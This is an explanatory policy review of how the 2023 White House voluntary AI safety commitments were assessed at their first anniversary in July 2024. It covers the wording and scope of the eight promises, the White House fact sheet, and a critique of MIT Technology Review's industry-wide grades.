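# One-year reviews of the 2023 White House AI commitments, July 2024

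## What had the companies promised, and who had signed by July 2024?

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Seven companies that build AI systems made them to President Joe Biden's administration in July 2023, eight more did so that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Around the first anniversary, the White House, journalists, critics and some of the companies published accounts of progress. Judging those accounts requires reading the commitments closely, because their wording is exact in some places and vague in others.

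The promises grew out of several months of contact between the administration and the industry. In May 2023 the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House fact sheet that announced the first signatories on 21 July. The administration also consulted 20 other governments on the commitments. Federal AI policy then consisted mostly of non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks, as Michael Depp observed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

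Alongside the fact sheet, the White House released *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a fuller text that numbers the promises and groups them under safety (1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). It gives the detail needed to check claims of progress.

### The eight commitments

1. Red-teaming. In red-teaming, people attack or probe an AI system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The companies commit to doing this both internally and with independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They are to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a system to tools, including control of physical equipment; the capacity of a model to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. They also commit to research on interpretability, meaning how a system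 arrives at its decisions, and on robustness against misuse.

2. Information sharing. The companies commit to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The last category includes jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The concrete act is to establish or join a forum that develops shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

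3. Protection of model weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, billions or even trillions of them in a file, and whoever copies the file can run the model. The companies agree to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They will limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in a secure environment.

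4. Outside reporting of flaws. The companies will set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or will extend an existing bug bounty to their AI systems. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

5. Marking of AI-generated content. The companies will develop watermarking (a signal hidden in the content), provenance (data attached to it that records its origin), or both, for audio and visual material. The mark has to identify the service or model but not the user. The companies will also build tools with which a person can check whether a piece of content came from their system. Systems that a company introduced before it had developed its watermark fall outside the promise, and so does material that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

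6. Public reporting. For each significant new model release within scope, the companies will publish a report on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. It should include the safety evaluations they conducted, the results of adversarial testing, and the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias. They may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. One form such a report can take is a model card, a document that states a model's abilities, limits and intended uses.

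7. Research on societal risks. The companies will prioritise research on harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. They commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.

8. AI for public problems. The companies will support the development of frontier systems, the most capable of their time, for purposes such as climate change mitigation, early cancer detection and defence against cyber threats. They will also support the training of students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

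Some of these promises are easier to check than others. An outsider can look for a bounty programme or a published report, but cannot see whether a company restricts access to its model weights unless the company describes its practice. Commitments 7 and 8 mostly set broad aims, with no quantity or end point. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own criteria to score the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, because the text of the commitments does not specify how much is enough. They found commitment 7 the clearest example of vagueness, and asked what would count as satisfactory protection of children.

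Commitment 2 has a similar weakness. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety, five days after the July 2023 announcement. By launching it, the four companies did the one thing the commitment firmly required. The text says only that the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of findings, so membership alone is weak evidence that companies have shared information.

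Readers who know only the fact sheet could also expect too much of commitment 5. The fact sheet describes it as a way for users to know when content is AI-generated, but the numbered text covers audio and visual content, not writing. In the CNAS commentary, Caleb Withers called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day generally worked with text. He also warned that people can usually defeat a watermark by deliberately editing the content.

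The commitments leave companies two decisions that matter a great deal for safety: whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and what to do with the results of red-teaming. The fact sheet mentions releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but Ee and O'Brien found no detail on how a company should make that choice. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the line "a gaping hole". After Meta released its Llama 2 model that July, an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the commitments do not specify how test results should affect the decision to launch. On a literal reading, a company could find a serious hazard in testing, disclose its procedures, release the model anyway and still have kept commitment 1.

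### Three rounds of signing

Sixteen companies had signed by the end of July 2024.

| Date | Signatories | Models within scope |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the current industry frontier |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | More powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model |
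| 26 July 2024 | Apple | Not specified in the announcement |

Tim Fist of CNAS judged that the first seven included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. The second group, announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was more mixed, and some of its members work mainly at other points in the supply chain. Wang and colleagues considered certain promises a poor fit for these companies, since a company that largely does not develop models has few weights to guard. Apple was the last to sign, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of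 Apple's product launches that June, in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024).

The second group agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It keeps the same eight headings but adds several qualifiers. Red-teaming and the work of the information-sharing forum are to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Companies need to address the five areas of red-teaming only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". According to a new sentence in the preamble, companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. These qualifiers could remove much of the substance for a signatory that builds business software on top of other companies' models.

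### Which models the promises cover

The largest change was in which models the commitments cover. In the July 2023 text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to surpass the models already released, which the text lists as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Under the September text, these commitments cover a new model if it surpasses the most advanced model that the same company has produced.

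Suppose a company whose best model is weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time, launches an improved model that still falls short of GPT-4. The July clause doesn't cover the launch, so the company doesn't have to red-team the new model, offer a bounty for flaws in it or publish a report on it. The September clause requires all three, because the new model beats the company's previous best. Fist noted in the CNAS commentary that the July clause exempted systems no more capable than GPT-4 and seemed to exempt narrow systems built for a single purpose as well.

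For a company already at the frontier, the two clauses have nearly the same effect, because under either one a new model has to surpass the company's own best model. Neither clause covers a smaller or cheaper model that such a company releases below its flagship, although the public may use that model more. The texts also contain no test for "overall more powerful", and a model may lead on one kind of task and trail on another.

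The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day of signing, in which case the July 2023 commitments cover every model that later overtook GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals, or to the day of a model's launch, in which case they cover only models that surpassed everything else in the industry at that time. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of generative models, which fits the first reading better. The choice affects how many releases a reviewer should count by July 2024.

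The scope limit appears in commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 but not in 2, 7 and 8, so a signatory could not cite the modest power of its models as a reason for failing to act on information sharing or societal research.

### Deadlines, monitoring and duration

The companies agreed to start immediately, but the text set no deadline for completing anything and named no monitor. Only commitment 6 requires public reporting, and it covers each new model, not a company's progress on the other commitments. Wang and colleagues noted that a company may therefore keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. Outside reviewers cannot treat a company's silence as proof of a breach or count it as compliance.

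Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, made the same point about accountability in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called for enforceable rules. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met particular commitments, especially in security, where he saw a large difference between a measure on paper and one good enough to reduce the risk. The White House made a modest promise in its July fact sheet to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The corresponding sentence in the September fact sheet does not mention reminders.

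Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke a public promise, using its power over unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency had done so before. It would presumably find it easier to build a case on a missing report than on a failure to "prioritise" research.

The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, the protection of their weights and their red-teaming results to the government. The initial threshold for reporting was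 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The order also gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming.

President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo the commitments. A later order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, expands voluntary federal oversight but does not establish formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

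## What did the White House report at the anniversary?

The White House published its anniversary fact sheet on 26 July 2024, five days after the commitments turned one. The timing had more to do with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed exactly 270 days earlier and which gave federal agencies 270 days to finish some tasks. In June, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and industry, that agencies had met every deadline so far and could not miss the one on 26 July.

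The White House announced that Apple had agreed to the commitments and that agencies had reported completing all the 270-day actions under the executive order on schedule. Two sentences near the top of the announcement cover the commitments. In one, the White House noted that the order built on promises from 15 companies. In the other, it described Apple's signature as "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". It did not describe what the 15 earlier signatories had done since signing.

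### Who carried out the listed actions

Most of the fact sheet is a list of 19 actions that federal bodies completed, grouped under four headings.

| Part of the fact sheet | Actions by government | Actions by signatories | Where companies come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks to safety and security | 5 | 0 | As readers of new guidance, and as recipients of an appeal to curb image-based sexual abuse |
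| Bringing AI talent into government | 2 | 0 | Unnamed members of the "technology ecosystem" support public interest technology, with nearly $100 million in funding |
| Advancing responsible AI innovation | 7 | 0 | As possible partners in a research computing pilot, and as readers of a guide to designing AI for schools |
| Advancing US leadership abroad | 5 | 0 | As contributors of comments on a plan for AI standards |

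The funding in the second row comes closest to an exception, since some of the money may have come from signatories. It was meant to help bring technologists into government service, which is not among the eight promises. The White House described the table at the end of the fact sheet, too, as a summary of federal agencies' activities. Apple's decision to sign is therefore the only act by a signatory in the fact sheet. The Washington Times (2024) accurately described the document as a progress report on the federal government's efforts to implement the order.

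None of the 19 actions imposed binding rules on AI developers, so the government's work had not replaced the commitments, which were still in effect in July 2024.

### Agency work that bears on the commitments

Several of the actions concern the same subjects as the commitments. The closest match is draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. These models are large, trained on huge datasets, and adaptable to many purposes. According to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*, the draft's objectives for developers include anticipating misuse, managing the risk of misuse before deploying a model, managing the risk of theft, collecting information about misuse after deployment, and being transparent about these risks.

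The objective on theft overlaps with commitment 3, on model weights, and the objective on transparency overlaps with commitment 6, on public reporting. The objective on deployment goes further than commitment 1, because under the draft a company should have the risk under control before it releases the model, while commitment 1 does not tie the decision to launch to the test results. The draft was guidance for future conduct, and the institute was taking comments until 9 September, so no company could yet have followed a final version. Buchanan had explained in June that the government would base its later questions to developers on this guidance, and he expected companies to change their procedures because of it.

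NIST had also sent the White House a report on tools and techniques for reducing the risks of synthetic content, the subject of commitment 5. Axios' *White House hits latest AI EO deadlines* (2024) records that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, submitted a report on authenticating and labelling content in June, apparently the same one. A survey of labelling techniques could help a company build a watermark, but it does not show whether Google or Meta had built one, or whether the mark survived editing.

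The Department of Energy came closer to examining the models themselves. It was using its testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems) to evaluate the safety and security of AI models, with particular attention to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. Such tests would provide some evidence about the products that signatories had released, but less about how the companies had behaved. The White House did not name any of the models or report any results.

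The White House could have published the same list of 19 actions even if every signatory had ignored all eight promises for a year. Evidence of company conduct would have included, for each new model within scope, whether outside experts had tested it and what the company had published about it. It would also have included, for each company, whether it had a bounty programme covering AI systems and how it restricted access to unreleased weights.

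### What "complete" meant

Outsiders also could not fully check the claim about the agencies, because FedScoop noted that the White House had reported all the 270-day actions as complete without making all of them public. One unpublished item was a memorandum on AI in national security. A White House spokesperson confirmed that it had gone to the President and that the administration would release the unclassified parts, but gave no date. Another was a Commerce Department report on models with widely available weights. A department spokesperson told FedScoop that the White House had the report and that it would be published the next week. The third was initial guidance for agencies on balancing openness about data against security concerns when training AI. The Chief Data Officers Council, the federal body responsible for the guidance, did not immediately answer FedScoop's request for a copy.

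The report on weights was the most relevant of the three to the commitments, which say almost nothing about when a company should let anyone download a model. The government's recommendations were not yet public on the day of the announcement.

These gaps are modest. Two of the three documents had reached the White House, and the administration later listed both among its published work. The agencies also had a list of tasks with due dates, which the companies lacked. Buchanan could tell Tech Brew that the government had done "100% of deliverables on schedule" because the order defined both. Nobody could calculate an equivalent figure for most of the commitments.

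### Apple's signature

Apple's decision to sign drew most of the headlines, but the White House did not describe any testing that Apple had done or any changes it planned to make. Apple signed while it was still preparing to release Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that it had presented in June and that the commitments were most likely to affect.

Press accounts varied in how closely they followed the text of the commitments. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Adopt Voluntary AI Safeguards Established by Biden* (2024) said that signatories commit to testing their systems for discriminatory tendencies, security flaws and national security risks, which is a fair summary of commitment 1. Ayyub and Shakil's Reuters article, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, said the companies had committed to ensuring that AI's power "is not used for destructive purposes". No company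 had promised that, since the commitments require tests, reports, safeguards and research. A company could carry out all of them and someone could still use its model destructively.

Tech Brew mentioned that experts doubted the value of pledges that could not be enforced. Buchanan told the same outlet that Apple's agreement showed how widely the industry had accepted the commitments. Sixteen signatures support that claim. They are weaker evidence for the word "cornerstone", if it means that the promises had changed how companies build and release AI. Apple's signature is no evidence of such a change, because the company had only just made its promise.

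### What officials said about the companies elsewhere

Outside the fact sheet, officials did comment on the signatories, always favourably. Buchanan made the most specific remarks on the June podcast. When the host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether companies sent their reports on new models to the White House first, he said no, because they had made their commitments to the public as well as to the President. He said companies published a fairly lengthy report on their testing whenever they released a major system, and named Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. Because anyone could read these reports, he argued, "everyone can hold the companies accountable" for keeping their promises.

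This was a factual claim about commitment 6, and anyone can test it by comparing each report's date and contents with the model's release. It covered three of the 15 companies that had signed by then. It also left the checking to the public. Haddad doubted that the public would do it, objecting that people do not even read their privacy settings, and she later suggested that Buchanan was probably one of the few people reading the reports. He replied that the reports had received much more attention than a typical privacy setting.

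On 11 July the same network held an event in Washington to mark the anniversary, with senior White House officials in the audience. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, spoke on stage with Haddad. Seth Center, an acting special envoy at the State Department, represented the administration on the panel that followed. The Washington AI Network (2024) wrote afterwards that the discussion had underscored "significant progress" since the commitments began, but its account gives no example of a promise kept. The account is weak evidence because the network was describing its own event.

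In a statement to MIT Technology Review for its anniversary article that month, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson thanked companies for their progress and renewed the call for legislation. She did not distinguish between companies or between commitments. She had been more definite about the agencies in June, when she told Axios that they had met all of the order's deadlines so far.

Buchanan went further in September. Hughes (2024), in *Companies that made AI commitments are upholding them*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Buchanan thought the disclosures companies had made as a result of their agreements with the White House gave genuine insight into AI models. The headline attributes to him the broader view that the companies were upholding the commitments, the closest any official came to a verdict. Disclosures can support that verdict on public reporting, but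 they support it on the protection of model weights only if a company has disclosed how it protects them.

### The fact sheet of October 2024

The White House could still have reviewed the signatories on the first anniversary of the executive order, 30 October 2024. That day it published a much longer fact sheet, announcing that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions on schedule. The fact sheet does not mention the 2023 commitments.

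The fact sheet mentions companies in three places. Developers of the most powerful systems had notified the Commerce Department of their red-teaming results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Two leading developers, which the White House did not name, had signed agreements under which the AI Safety Institute had begun to test major new models before release. Some AI developers and data providers had made voluntary commitments on sexual-abuse images, a separate set of pledges from that September. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* called the document a scorecard of achievements and mentioned voluntary agreements with industry among its contents. The fact sheet does not score the eight promises of 2023, though a reader could take Brookings' description to include them.

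The notifications to the Commerce Department are the most interesting of the three because they show that the government held relevant evidence. The government had been requiring them since the winter under the Defense Production Act, a wartime law that lets it demand information from industry, according to the White House's January fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Buchanan stressed that this reporting was separate from the voluntary commitments and much more detailed than what companies published. So by October some officials had seen red-teaming results from at least some developers. The White House reported that the results had arrived but did not describe their content.

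### Could the White House have checked?

The administration had a reasonable defence for publishing a fact sheet about government action a year on. The companies had never agreed to a monitor or to a standard for judging whether they had done enough, and officials had said from the start that they needed more power. On the day of the first signing, Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, argued that legislation would be necessary to bring in experts and to give the government authority to hold the private sector accountable, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). A year later Buchanan listed things the government still could not do, such as compel companies to tell the public about their training data or require them to make their AI systems more secure. The White House had also described the commitments in September 2023 as an "important bridge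 to government action".

But in an interview with NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2023), Zients had promised that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments". Asking 15 companies for a written update is a much smaller step than enforcement, and it requires no new law. Officials could have published the answers and noted who had not replied, without judging whether any company had done enough.

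The defence is also more convincing for some promises than for others. The government had no agreed way to inspect how a company stores its weights, and it may have had good reason to keep security details and test results confidential. But bounty programmes and model reports are public by nature, so a few staff could have listed which signatories had them, using the documents that Buchanan said everyone could see.

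## How did MIT Technology Review check the companies, and what did it conclude?

On 22 July 2024, four days before the White House fact sheet, MIT Technology Review published Melissa Heikkilä's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Heikkilä had asked the seven original signatories for details of their work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, while Inflection declined to comment. The magazine later updated the article with information from Meta. The review did not cover the eight companies that signed in September 2023, and Apple had not yet signed.

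Two outside experts reviewed the replies at the magazine's request. Merve Hickok is president and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and lectures at the University of Michigan. Rishi Bommasani worked at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and later co-wrote the scoring study by Wang and colleagues. Heikkilä also quoted Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, on self-regulation and audits.

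The experts commented, but the magazine awarded the grades and presented them as its own assessment. It gave each commitment one grade for the whole industry rather than grading companies individually, so the article doesn't show whether Google did better than Amazon on public reporting, or which company lowered a grade. It mentions individual companies only as examples of what the group had done.

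| Commitment | Grade | What the companies mainly cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Good | Internal and external tests of their models |
| 2. Information sharing | More work is needed | Membership of industry and government bodies |
| 3. Protection of model weights | Good | Encryption, access controls, wider cybersecurity programmes |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | More work is needed | Bug bounties and reporting forms |
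| 5. Marking of AI-generated content | Good | Watermarks and provenance data |
| 6. Public reporting | More work is needed | Model cards |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | Research teams, publications and funding |
| 8. AI for public problems | Very good | Tools for science, medicine and disaster response |

Heikkilä found welcome progress but had large caveats. She credited the companies with watermarks, better red-teaming and new ways to share good practice, but thought these technical measures were too narrow for harms that also have social causes. She also listed subjects that the commitments leave out. Bommasani doubted whether the commitments had caused the changes.

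Hickok was more critical. She saw some good practices in how companies handled their own products, but called the companies "nowhere near where we need them to be in terms of good governance". Hindi (2024) repeated the remark for the University of Michigan in *Hickok*, whose headline applied "nowhere near" to the development of safe and trustworthy AI. Hickok was talking about governance and the protection of rights at large, which go well beyond the eight promises, so her remark is compatible with a grade of "Good" on any one of them.

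### Safety: commitments 1 and 2

All six companies that replied said both staff and outsiders probe their models. OpenAI described a preparedness team that tests models for cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for the ability to persuade people to do harmful things. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 before release with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. It also let METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, do an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Microsoft worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to reduce the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image generator.

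The magazine graded this "Good" because it considered testing across a wide range of risks important, but Hickok said independent researchers should have broader access to the models. Her concern is reasonable, because outside testers invited by a company can examine only what the company lets them see. The White House text also covers every major release within scope, so Anthropic's account of how it tested Claude 3.5 is weak evidence for judging a year of releases by six companies.

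On information sharing, the companies mostly listed organisations they belonged to. Amazon and Meta had joined the Frontier Model Forum. All seven signatories were members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group NIST had set up to work on standards and evaluation. Google also cited MLCommons, an engineering consortium where it had worked with academics on a safety benchmark.

Bommasani thought that working through the Forum, a nonprofit that the companies fund, might not fit the spirit of the commitment. But he also thought it could let competitors share safety information that they would normally keep from each other, which he considered valuable even if the public learned nothing. The magazine concluded "More work is needed" because it could not tell how much of the activity would change anything and how much was for show.

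A list of memberships cannot settle that doubt. Companies may have warned each other about new jailbreaks in private, since they had good reason not to publicise a flaw that others had yet to fix. An outside reviewer would need other evidence of these warnings, such as a count of those sent or a rival's confirmation that it had changed a safeguard in response.

### Security: commitments 3 and 4

Microsoft said it encrypts its model weights and applies strong identity and access controls when it deploys its most capable proprietary models. Anthropic had published details of its protections within days of signing, including limits on who can access the weights and checks on its suppliers. OpenAI had announced six security measures it was still developing, including extending cryptographic protection to AI hardware. The magazine rated commitment 3 "Good" because all the companies said they had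 taken extra measures, though it saw little consensus on the best way to protect a model.

The most common response to commitment 4 was a bug bounty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one that covered AI systems, and Amazon had a web form for security researchers to report flaws. The magazine did not consider bounties comprehensive enough. It wanted examples of successful audits, in which an outside party examines a system or a company against a standard, and pointed out that the European Union's AI Act would require companies to conduct audits.

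Nonnecke explained that such examples were scarce because people were still working out how to audit AI well. She expected this to take years, since the standards have to cover a system's effects on society as well as its technical behaviour. She also worried that the first companies to commission audits could set poor precedents by defining and measuring some risks while overlooking others. Bounties have a similar limitation, because they reward only the flaws that fall within the programme's rules. If outsiders report few flaws in a year, the model may have few, or the rules may exclude the important ones.

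### Trust: commitments 5 to 8

Google had built SynthID to watermark content from its Gemini models, Meta had built Stable Signature for images, and Amazon was adding an invisible watermark to every picture from its Titan image generator. Anthropic had no watermarking tool, which was defensible because its Claude models did not generate images. Some companies had also joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

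The magazine called watermarking experimental and still unreliable, but graded the commitment "Good" because the research and the support for a common standard encouraged it, especially in an election year. Bommasani was more cautious. He saw a natural preference for technical approaches to risk in the replies, and asked whether watermarks help with the social concerns that make people want to know if a machine made something.

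Heikkilä observed that commitment 6 was worded loosely enough for companies to technically meet it with widely varying levels of transparency. Most of them cited model cards, and Microsoft had also published its first annual report on how it builds and oversees applications that use generative AI. MIT Technology Review graded the commitment "More work is needed". Hickok wanted companies to disclose more about their governance structures, their financial relationships with each other, the origin of training data, the training process, safety incidents and energy use.

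The magazine rated the companies' research on societal risks "Very good". Anthropic reported that it had a team working on the subject and had published research on deception, jailbreaks and ways to reduce discrimination. Google had put money into a fund for safety research run through the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft had committed $20 million in computing credits to a national research programme. The magazine acknowledged that some of the largest and richest AI laboratories could easily meet this commitment. It also reported critics' objection that safety research draws attention and money away from more immediate harms such as discrimination and bias.

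The grade understates that objection, because commitment 7 names bias and discrimination first. If the critics were right, the companies were spending generously on research while neglecting part of what they had promised to study. To find out, a reviewer would need to sort each company's research by topic and compare each topic's share with the year before. Neither total spending nor a list of papers chosen by the company would answer the question.

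The magazine gave its other "Very good" rating for using AI to address public problems. Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of biological molecules, and GraphCast, which makes medium-range weather forecasts. Microsoft had used satellite images and AI to aid the response to the wildfires on Maui, in Hawaii. The drug maker Pfizer, one of the companies' customers, had used Claude to study trends in cancer research. The magazine found some of the scientific work exciting and did not fault the companies for not yet having prevented cancer, which it considered a very high bar.

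These are real achievements, at least in Google DeepMind's case, but they are weak evidence that the commitment changed what the companies did. AlphaFold 3 continued a line of research that was years old when Google signed. A drug company's use of a chatbot to review research is ordinary business for the firm that sells the chatbot. Commitment 8 doesn't set an amount of such work, so any large AI developer could keep it by carrying on as before.

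### An action taken and an effect shown

Amazon and Anthropic told the magazine that they worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Bommasani wanted to know more about how the companies' measures reduced the risk. He argued that companies should show that their actions have the desired effect, as well as report what they do.

The work with Thorn was recent. In April 2024, nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to principles for preventing their systems from producing or spreading child sexual abuse material (Thorn, 2024). Each also agreed to publish progress updates. Amazon had not yet joined, although its cloud division's responsible-AI team had helped outline the principles. Heikkilä's article appeared three months after the agreement, so companies could describe what they had started but had had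 little time to measure results.

Figures came later, in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), which collected reports from the companies for the year to April 2025. Its survey had separate questions about the steps a company had taken and about numbers measuring their impact. The answers show that the steps taken and the measured impact can differ widely.

Anthropic said it compares uploaded images with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Since joining the agreement, it said, it had detected 859 instances and reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. This is much better evidence than the statement that Anthropic works with Thorn, because it shows that a safeguard was running and caught illegal files, though not how many it missed. The list can match only images that someone has already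 identified, and Anthropic was still looking for adequate tools to detect new ones.

Google reported writing more than 19,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful material and evaluating over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Anthropic said it had stress-tested all of its models for the same risks. These statements describe the amount of testing, but to judge its effect, a reader would need to know how often the models failed, and how often they failed on the same prompts after the company made changes. Meta described how it filters training data, tests models and blocks prompts, but gave no counts. Amazon pointed to its own transparency report.

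A number labelled as a measure of impact can still mislead. Mistral AI, a French developer that never signed the White House commitments, reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for child sexual abuse material. Portnoff and Simpson explained in a footnote that this figure refers to Mistral's general filter for sexual content. Such filters can miss abuse material because it may be crudely produced, made to hide where it was filmed, or contain no nudity. The figure therefore measures how much data Mistral filtered, but not how much of the abuse material the filter removed.

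Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, detected 3,302 prompts for abusive images and saw a sharp fall in the most recent quarter. The fall would mean that children were safer if Invoke's bans had deterred people, but not if those people had moved to another service or learned to phrase their requests so that the detector missed them.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, was more favorable. It listed hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content and hundreds of abusive models removed from platforms, and concluded that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The counts support the claim that companies stopped many individual attempts, but they are weaker evidence about the overall risk, because Thorn had not verified the companies' data and had no figure for the harm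 that would have occurred otherwise. Thorn acknowledged that outside evaluators may find problems that internal teams miss.

US law forbids anyone to create child sexual abuse material, even to test a safety system, and Meta cited that as a limit on its red-teaming. The law gives companies a partial excuse for not measuring their safeguards in this area, because they cannot ask an image generator for illegal pictures and count how many it produces. That excuse does not apply to most of the eight commitments. Microsoft or OpenAI, for example, could legally measure how often a jailbreak works before and after a fix.

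Bommasani's distinction also weakens the "Good" rating for watermarking. Invoke told Thorn that every image created with its software carries data about its origin, and Civitai, a site that hosts AI models, said the same of images and videos generated there. Portnoff and Simpson still listed adversarial testing of these methods as unfinished at both companies, because people can strip the data from a file. Even if every image carries the data when it is created, it is unclear how many still do when people see them on social media.

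### How well the grades hold up

The magazine published no criteria for its grades. It did not explain what separates "Good" from "Very good", or whether it would have given any grade lower than "More work is needed". Readers have to infer the standard from the reasons it gave, and that standard appears to vary between commitments.

Five of the six companies that replied to MIT Technology Review had a bounty program covering AI systems, which is enough to meet the numbered text of commitment 4. Read literally, that commitment was one of the better kept. It still received one of the lowest grades because the magazine wanted audits, which the numbered text does not mention.

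On commitment 3, Microsoft and Anthropic gave relevant answers about access to the weights. But the article also counted Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative and OpenAI's grants for researchers who build cyber defences, which mainly help other people protect their systems. The examples include little about how the companies would catch an employee trying to copy the weights, although the numbered text requires that too. The magazine still gave a "Good". Wang and colleagues later used public evidence to score 16 companies on this commitment and found an average of 17%.

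This is partly because the magazine used the short wording of each commitment from the White House fact sheet. The fact sheet refers to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities", which is broad enough to include audits, and doesn't mention bounties, so the magazine's demand was a reasonable reading of it. But even the short version of commitment 3 mentions safeguards against insider threats, so the wording cannot explain why that grade was so lenient.

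The choice of wording also affects commitment 6. Hickok's requests for information on finances, energy use and training data are sensible, but the numbered text doesn't require reports to include any of it. The magazine could instead have checked the year's model cards against the text's requirements.

Heikkilä discussed the child-safety work with Thorn under red-teaming, but the promise to protect children belongs to commitment 7. If the magazine had considered that work there, Bommasani's request for evidence of results would have counted against one of its two highest grades. The magazine marked the companies down on information sharing because it could not see meaningful change, but it did not apply the same test to the research it graded "Very good".

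Another limitation is that the companies chose what to tell the magazine and had no reason to volunteer failures. Nonnecke described them as "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated" (also quoted in CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*) and wondered whether they verified themselves rigorously. Hickok and Bommasani, who reviewed the replies from outside, could notice when an answer was vague or irrelevant, but they could not tell from a written reply whether Microsoft had encrypted every copy of its weights.

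The article also gives each commitment a single grade, whether or not outsiders can check the companies' claims. A "Good" for watermarks in public products therefore looks the same as a "Good" for security that almost nobody outside the company can inspect.

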